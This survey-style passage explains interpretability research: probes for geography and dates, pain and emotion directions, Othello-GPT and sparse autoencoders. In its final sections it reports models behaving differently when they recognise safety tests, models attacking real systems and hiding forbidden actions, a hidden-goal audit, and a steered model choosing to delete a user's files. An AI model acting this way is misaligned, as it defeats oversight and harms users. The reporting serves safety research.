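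To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict where that country's places were. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the 70B model, this share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training, compared with 0.5 for random guesses. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but at the wrong distance. The researchers call this weak evidence for a real map, since broader yes-or-no features, such as one for a whole region, could produce the same result.

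### Random labels and smaller probes

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from this. Their main example was predicting parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might always be a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

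| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn almost any labels. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy only slightly and made the probe much more selective.

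Later work questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that giving each word a single label removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe.

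The probe can't have produced the map by memorising whole names, because it was tested on names it hadn't seen. The nearest equivalent of a control task is to shuffle the answers among the names. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, did this for Llama-2 13B with properties such as birth year, latitude and population. They also limited the probe to a few directions in the 5,120-dimensional activations. With only seven directions, the probe predicted the model's birth-year answers with an R² of 0.91, while probes given shuffled answers or random vectors failed.

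So the activations contain information about dates and places. But because shuffling destroys every connection between a name and its answer, this control can't distinguish a map from a set of word associations.

### The same names as static vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the word associations directly. He replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors from three widely used collections, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, averaging the vectors over the words in each name. He kept the same kind of probe and the same training and test names. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

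Places in the same region share vocabulary, which gives static vectors information about location even though none contains a coordinate. In GloVe, names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. The theory behind the circle of months suggests that a linear probe can use this information because the vectors vary smoothly with position when co-occurrence does.

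Llama-2 still did much better, so Barenholtz examined what its extra accuracy consisted of. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96. Predicting the year of a person's death from the century alone gives an R² of almost exactly 1, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years. An R² of 0.9 on these datasets is therefore possible without ordering places within countries or people within centuries.

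Some of the advantage also comes from knowing which place a name refers to. An average of word vectors can't distinguish the country of Georgia from the American state. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. The table covers only names with an article vector. The errors are medians, and the within-country column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude after subtracting each country's average.

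| Representation | Latitude / longitude, R² | Error | Latitude within countries | Year of death, R² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 | 124 years |
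| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and Llama-2 7B's on year of death. But their typical error on places is about the distance from Paris to Moscow, twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. R² doesn't reflect this gap because it squares the errors, so it depends mostly on the largest ones. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already matched to the right article, whereas Llama-2 has to identify it from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets. They show that fixed associations can produce this kind of result, but they don't show that Llama-2 has nothing beyond such associations.

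Another of Barenholtz's tests suggests that Llama-2's activations contain some geography finer than the country. He removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its overall R² was about zero, but its predictions within countries had a correlation of 0.55 with the true latitudes, compared with 0.35 before the removal. A probe trained on the whole world makes little use of this finer geography because separating countries lowers its error much more. The same procedure found almost no ordering of people within centuries.

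Barenholtz did not reanalyse the American places. They are all in one country, so knowing the country does not help locate them, yet Llama-2 7B still reached 0.80. States could play the role there that countries play in the world data. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used a probe that also learns which functions of a place or date are easiest to predict. In Llama-2 7B, linear functions of the activations approximately separated many of the states from each other, and did the same for the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

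Barenholtz also repeated the held-out test with whole continents left out. Every representation, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. This is a hard test, because a probe trained without the Americas has almost no training examples at those longitudes. When he left out periods of history instead, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors all scored below zero.

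### Pain and emotion

The same comparison matters for claims about a model's inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short texts such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", half of them about physical or other kinds of pain and half about fear, anger, harmless sensations and similar subjects. The pain direction is the difference between the average activations for the two halves:

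$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s\in P} h_s \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s\in C} h_s$$

*P* is the set of pain sentences and *C* the set of controls. Tagliabue and colleagues then removed the components along which the control sentences vary most. To score a new sentence, they measured how far its activation lies along *v*.

The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control sentence. On sentences left out when computing the direction, the language models reached 0.91 to 1.00. Barenholtz followed the same steps with averaged static vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. The static direction was much worse at separating pain from intense pleasure, at 0.66 to 0.71, whereas every language model separated the two.

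Tagliabue and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper with tests that depend on who is suffering. In the language models, the pain direction was more active when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when the user described their own suffering. Static vectors showed little of this difference, and in one collection it was reversed. The researchers also rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This removed about half of the direction's rise in activity above neutral conversations. An average of word vectors barely changes when "you're" becomes "I'm", so the models must be using the context. This is far from showing that a model is in pain, and Tagliabue and colleagues don't claim that it is.

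Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has directions for many emotions. They had the model write stories about characters feeling 171 emotions and computed a direction for each emotion from the activations. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so that the directions would reflect the concept rather than the word.

Because the original stories are not public, Barenholtz used 709 stories that a different model wrote from the same prompt, covering 12 emotions. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories on new topics, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even directions made only from the vectors for the twelve emotion words were correct for 28% to 33%. The ban removes the word "desperate" but leaves the arrest, the lost job and the departed wife, which people write about near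 that word.

Decoding an emotion from such stories is therefore weak evidence that Claude's representation of it is richer than a list of associated words. Other results in the study are harder to explain this way. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Claude has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and of the other speaker, and steering with the emotion directions changes its preferences and how often it misbehaves. Barenholtz says that static vectors can't be used to test the steering results.

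### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Barenholtz erased the countries and probed again but, unlike Lasri and colleagues in their work on BERT, did not check whether the model's behaviour changed. Gurnee and Tegmark did check, on a small scale. They found neurons in Llama-2 7B whose weights resembled the probe's directions and set them to zero one at a time. For one "space neuron", the ten predictions that worsened most were all about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. For another, most were the word "Europe" or a part of Europe. These neurons affect the output, but the pattern fits regional associations at least as well as coordinates.

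Steering gives more direct control. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama-2 13B about the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, while adding increasing amounts of one of their birth-year directions. The answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Subtracting the direction moved it back to the 1880s. The order was right, but the steps were uneven. A similar experiment raised the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a small German town, from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, presumably because these are familiar figures for a large country and for the world. Modell also changed the release years that Llama-2 7B gave for songs, films and books.

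Static vectors can't provide this kind of evidence because they don't produce any behaviour to change. But steering doesn't settle whether the model has a timeline, because a direction that stood for the vocabulary of the 1960s might also change the model's answer for Popper's birth year to 1968.

Tagliabue and colleagues tested the effect of their pain direction by asking models to choose between two buttons. They first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they have feelings, because the larger ones otherwise rarely engaged with the task. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chose to delete a user's poems and family photos, for each alternative and each added direction.

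| Alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A switch connected to nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Deleting the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

The random directions had the same length as the pain direction, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the network. The model also answered factual questions as accurately as before. Its choices are hard to interpret, though. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. It also did not choose relief from pain more often. In conversations where a user's abuse activated the direction without steering, the model chose the harmful button in 0 of 560 cases, so the steering results may not describe ordinary use.

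### The Othello board

The evidence that a model both has and uses a representation of its world is much stronger for a board game. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as "A4", not the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%. It did almost as well on new games after training on data without one of the four possible opening moves, so it can't have memorised the games.

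Word associations are a poor explanation here. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but the colour of each disc depends on the order of play, and averaging fixed vectors discards that order.

Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. They concluded that the representation was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. A probe can therefore fail because the researchers described the property differently from how the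 network represents it.

To test whether the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's own direction for a square to the residual stream in every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}$$

This edit should turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, which changes the set of legal moves. They compared the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the network's top *N* predictions and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had already made similar edits with their nonlinear probe, including to boards that no legal game can reach. On those boards, the average fell from 2.6 errors to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, yet it predicted the moves that the rules would allow.

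Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar representations of the board in seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama-2. But the legal moves in Othello depend on the exact state of the board, while ordinary text rarely requires a model to know where Lyon is to within a few kilometres. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested language models on more natural tasks and found that patching spatial information changed the models' answers, but that the information was fragmented and only weakly connected to their decisions.

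Even Othello-GPT doesn't always need the whole board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty, and a simpler rule may be enough to decide which ones are legal. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

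## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that researchers chose in advance, such as latitude or the colour of a disc, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. One direction became active in response to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or several other languages, and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this direction, the model's output identified it as the bridge.

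### More features than dimensions

The method rests on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a property as a direction in its activations, as BERT seems to do with grammatical number. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more properties than its activations have dimensions, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

The smallest useful example has three learned features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

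$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction and replace negative results with zero.

| Active features, each with strength 1 | Activation vector | Dot products | Final readings |
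|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly. Two active together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. At 50%, the share rises to four in seven.

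Larger spaces have much more room. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, so a network could use far more than 1,000 directions with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up, and with 300 features active at strength 1, the typical error in reading another feature would be about 0.5.

Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the example, the first coordinate changes whenever any of the three features is active, so a neuron with that activation would be hard to interpret on its own. Researchers disagree about how common such mixing is, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most neurons don't need untangling.

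### Training the dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each dictionary entry is, and a decoder, which adds up the corresponding directions. For an activation vector *x*, the two steps are

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of entry *i* and *f*ᵢ is its activation. The training program learns all the *w*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Researchers usually call each entry a feature, but an SAE feature may not match a learned feature that the model itself uses.

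The loss has two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activations, so that the SAE uses few features for each token. It includes the length of *d*ᵢ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every *d*ᵢ.

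The two terms pull in opposite directions. Suppose *x* consists of one feature with strength *a*, and its direction has length 1. The SAE then minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the minimum is at

$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 or less disappears. With λ = 0.6, the feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.7, and the cutoff rises to 0.3. A larger λ gives shorter lists of active features, which are easier to read, but it discards more of the model's activations and further understates the strength of the features that remain.

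Several variants avoid the understatement. TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero, so they don't need the second term. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave any activation above it unchanged. If the candidates are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, a TopK SAE with *k* = 1 keeps only the 0.9, and a JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 0.3 keeps the 0.9 and the 0.4. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists about a dozen designs, including gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is.

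A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y(x)\rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

A transcoder is more useful than an SAE for tracing how one feature leads to another, because it describes what a layer does to the activations rather than what they contain at one point in the network.

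Templeton and colleagues used the version with the penalty. They trained SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
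|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features.

### Naming a feature

Training produces a list of numbered directions without names. Researchers usually name a direction by searching a large collection of text for the passages that activate it most. Another method compares the direction with the vectors that the model uses to score its next token. Shu and colleagues show both methods for one feature. The passages that activated it most included one about cooking starch, and the tokens whose scores it raised most included "food" and "Foods". The two methods can give different results because the text that activates a feature may differ from the text that the feature makes the model write.

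The bridge feature came from the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. To check more systematically whether features matched their names, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Strong activations scored highly for all four features. Weak ones scored lower, and the bridge feature also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The researchers had chosen these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings don't show how clear a typical feature is.

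*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) objects that the name is misleading because the text usually has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge when this feature is active. Weak activations are much more common than strong ones, so a name based on the twenty strongest passages may not fit most of the others. Templeton and colleagues had already pointed out that the strongest activations have the greatest effect on the model's behaviour. This reasonably defends the name as a description of the feature's effect, but someone using the feature to detect mentions of the bridge would still need to ignore weak activations.

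The opposite error occurs when a feature stays inactive even though its subject appears. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, partly because an unbiased sample of texts about a concept is difficult to collect. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language they tested. It therefore doesn't just detect particular tokens, as the OPT neurons that respond to forms of "weather" do. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE itself was trained only on text.

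Other features depend on more than the subject of the text. One activated on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about directions. It also activated on division by zero and invalid inputs. Another activated on the name of a function that added numbers, but not one that multiplied them, even when the function only called another function that did the addition. A list of associated words could hardly produce this behavior, since the two versions of the code differed by little more than a symbol in an earlier line or the name of the function called.

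### Turning the feature up

To test whether a feature affects behaviour, Templeton and colleagues fixed its activation at a chosen value *s* at every token and left everything else as it was, including the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct:

$$x' = x + \big(s - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

With the bridge feature set to ten times its highest natural activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then offered the public a version of the model with the feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), this version's replies began to focus on the bridge.

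Setting the code-error feature to three times its maximum made the model predict an error message for code that had no error. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. With a small addition to the prompt, the model also rewrote the function with the variable spelled correctly, although Templeton and colleagues say this result depended on the exact prompt.

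These effects match the features' names but, as in other steering experiments, they may not show how the model ordinarily uses the features. Without intervention, a feature never reaches ten times its maximum activation. The experiment with corrected code used a negative activation, which an SAE feature can't have, so it put the model in a state that no input would normally cause.

### Split features and missing ones

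A larger SAE dictionary often divides existing concepts into several features. Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If an SAE recovered the list of concepts that a model uses, a larger dictionary should add concepts and leave the existing ones alone. Splitting can be useful, since the eleven features are more specific, but it means that the number of concepts in the list depends partly on the dictionary size that the researchers chose.

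A more serious problem is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A Is for Absorption* (2024). They studied features that seemed to respond to words starting with a particular letter. A feature for words starting with S might respond to nearly all of them and yet stay inactive for "short". The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and the word "short" by a direction *t*, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is then *s* + *t*, and the SAE can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

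| Dictionary entries used | Activations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *s* and *t* separately | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One combined direction, (*s* + *t*)/√2 | √2 | 1.41λ |

The combined direction has the lower loss, so training favours it. The entry for "short" absorbs the information about the first letter, and the general feature for S does not activate on that word. Someone looking only at that feature's strongest examples would not notice the gap. The same could happen whenever one concept implies another, as "owl" implies "bird". Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem.

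Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent this by training several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. If the dictionaries consist of the first *m* features for several sizes *m*, the loss includes a reconstruction error for each:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat x_{1:m}\rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The smallest dictionary has no room for a separate feature for "short", so its general feature has to activate on that word too. This reduces absorption but usually makes the reconstruction somewhat worse.

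The dictionary also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained an SAE with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of its features also appeared in a second run. The others may still describe something real, since the model could have learned more features than either dictionary can hold. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a model doesn't represent a concept just because one SAE has no feature for it.

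### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE that explains 65% of the variance leaves 35% unexplained, and the missing part could matter to the model. Researchers test this by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. Many papers report the result as the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

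*L*_zero is the loss after setting the activations to zero, which ruins the model. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.3, and the loss with zeros is 12. The share recovered is (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2.0), or 97%, even though the SAE causes a large drop in quality for a language model. The increase of 0.3 in the loss means that the model's probability for the right token falls by about a quarter on average (e^−0.3 = 0.74).

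Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed asking instead how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Earlier that year, OpenAI researchers had reported in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. These estimates are for one SAE at one layer, and tracing how features affect each other across layers requires inserting several.

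The conversion to compute relies on extrapolated curves, so the exact fractions are uncertain. The conversion also doesn't show which concepts are missing. An SAE could lose many small details that matter for predicting text and still contain the feature a researcher needs.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025 several groups therefore tested SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, some on a model's ordinary activations and others on a few SAE features. They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled training examples, or test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset by its validation results, adding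 SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve performance over the ordinary methods alone.

*AxBench* (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from existing written descriptions of SAE features, so each already had a feature that was supposed to represent it. One simple alternative to using that feature was to take the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept, as with the pain direction. Another was to describe the concept in a prompt. The table reports detection as AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is zero if any of the three is zero.

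| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Difference between averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |

SAEs did poorly at detection partly because of the feature descriptions. When *AxBench* used labelled examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept, the detection score rose above 0.9, but steering didn't improve.

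Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. The team reasoned that if harmful intent is one of the model's own concepts, a probe restricted to a few SAE features should ignore accidental patterns in the training data and work better on unfamiliar requests. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in its training data. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones.

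### Choosing better features and finding unknown ones

One reply is that researchers often steer with the wrong features. Some features mostly reflect the input and have little effect on the output, so a description based on the texts that activate them is a poor guide to steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov scored features by their effect on the output and discarded those with low scores. Steering then worked two to three times as well, which made SAEs competitive with methods that need labelled data. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines* responds directly to *AxBench*.

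The more important reply is that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Each gave the simpler methods a concept that somebody had already named, and usually labelled examples of it, so there was little reason to search through millions of directions. SAEs can help most when nobody knows what to look for, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) argues.

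SAEs have helped researchers make some discoveries. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used them to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises the name of a person, film or city. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about people it recognised, or invent facts about people it didn't. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and SAEs helped with some of their work. But those three also had the training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model, so the experiment doesn't show that SAEs were necessary.

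An SAE feature with a clear meaning can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then test with labelled examples and interventions. But researchers searching an SAE's features can miss something important without any sign that they have, because of absorption, random variation between dictionaries and the unexplained part of the activations.

Developers have continued to release large collections of SAEs. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, and training it took more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The collection has more than a trillion parameters in total. Researchers who use these collections avoid most of the training work, but any gaps in the dictionaries limit what they can find.

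A newer method also reconstructs activations, but uses ordinary language in place of the dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They have released trained versions for several open models. SAE research also continues, and the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes SAEs that work with averages over a whole turn of conversation instead of single tokens.

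### Changed priorities at two laboratories

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give SAEs lower priority. In December it explained a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. It now starts from a safety problem, looks for a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

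One reason was the team's experience with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. The researchers now think this measure taught them little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests. They still call SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but think the results didn't justify the work the field had put into them.

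Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a simple steering vector that represented this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete account of the network to do this, and directions from SAEs worked no better than the steering vector.

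Some researchers objected to the change. In a comment on the announcement, one argued that the most important scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity and are nearly impossible to plan. The team accepts that this might be true and that part of the field should continue basic research. It also says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with more time and investment.

Anthropic announced a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team had mainly worked towards fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

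Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with SAEs. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what those models represented internally when they acted.

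## Can single neurons be understood? Neuron evidence and written descriptions

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, researchers can't explain a network by listing what each neuron responds to. In late 2026 several studies argued that most neurons are much easier to interpret than this example suggests. If these studies are right, researchers could often do without SAEs and avoid the gaps in SAE dictionaries.

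### Writing a description and testing it

Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and other researchers at OpenAI automated the work by having GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

For each neuron, their program first showed GPT-4 some passages that activated the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only this description and some other passages, and estimated the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the estimates *s* and the real activations *a*:

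$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

The invented numbers below compare two descriptions of the same neuron on four tokens.

| Token | Real activation | Estimate from "references to Colorado" | Estimate from "names of cities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Rockies | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Boston | 0 | 0 | 10 |
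| lunch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first description scores 0.99 and the second 0.12. In the real study, just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8. Anthropic researchers got a similarly poor result that year with a small one-layer language model. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic. GPT-4 may have written a bad description of a simple neuron, or written a good one and then made bad estimates from it.

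### Ninety percent with one main job

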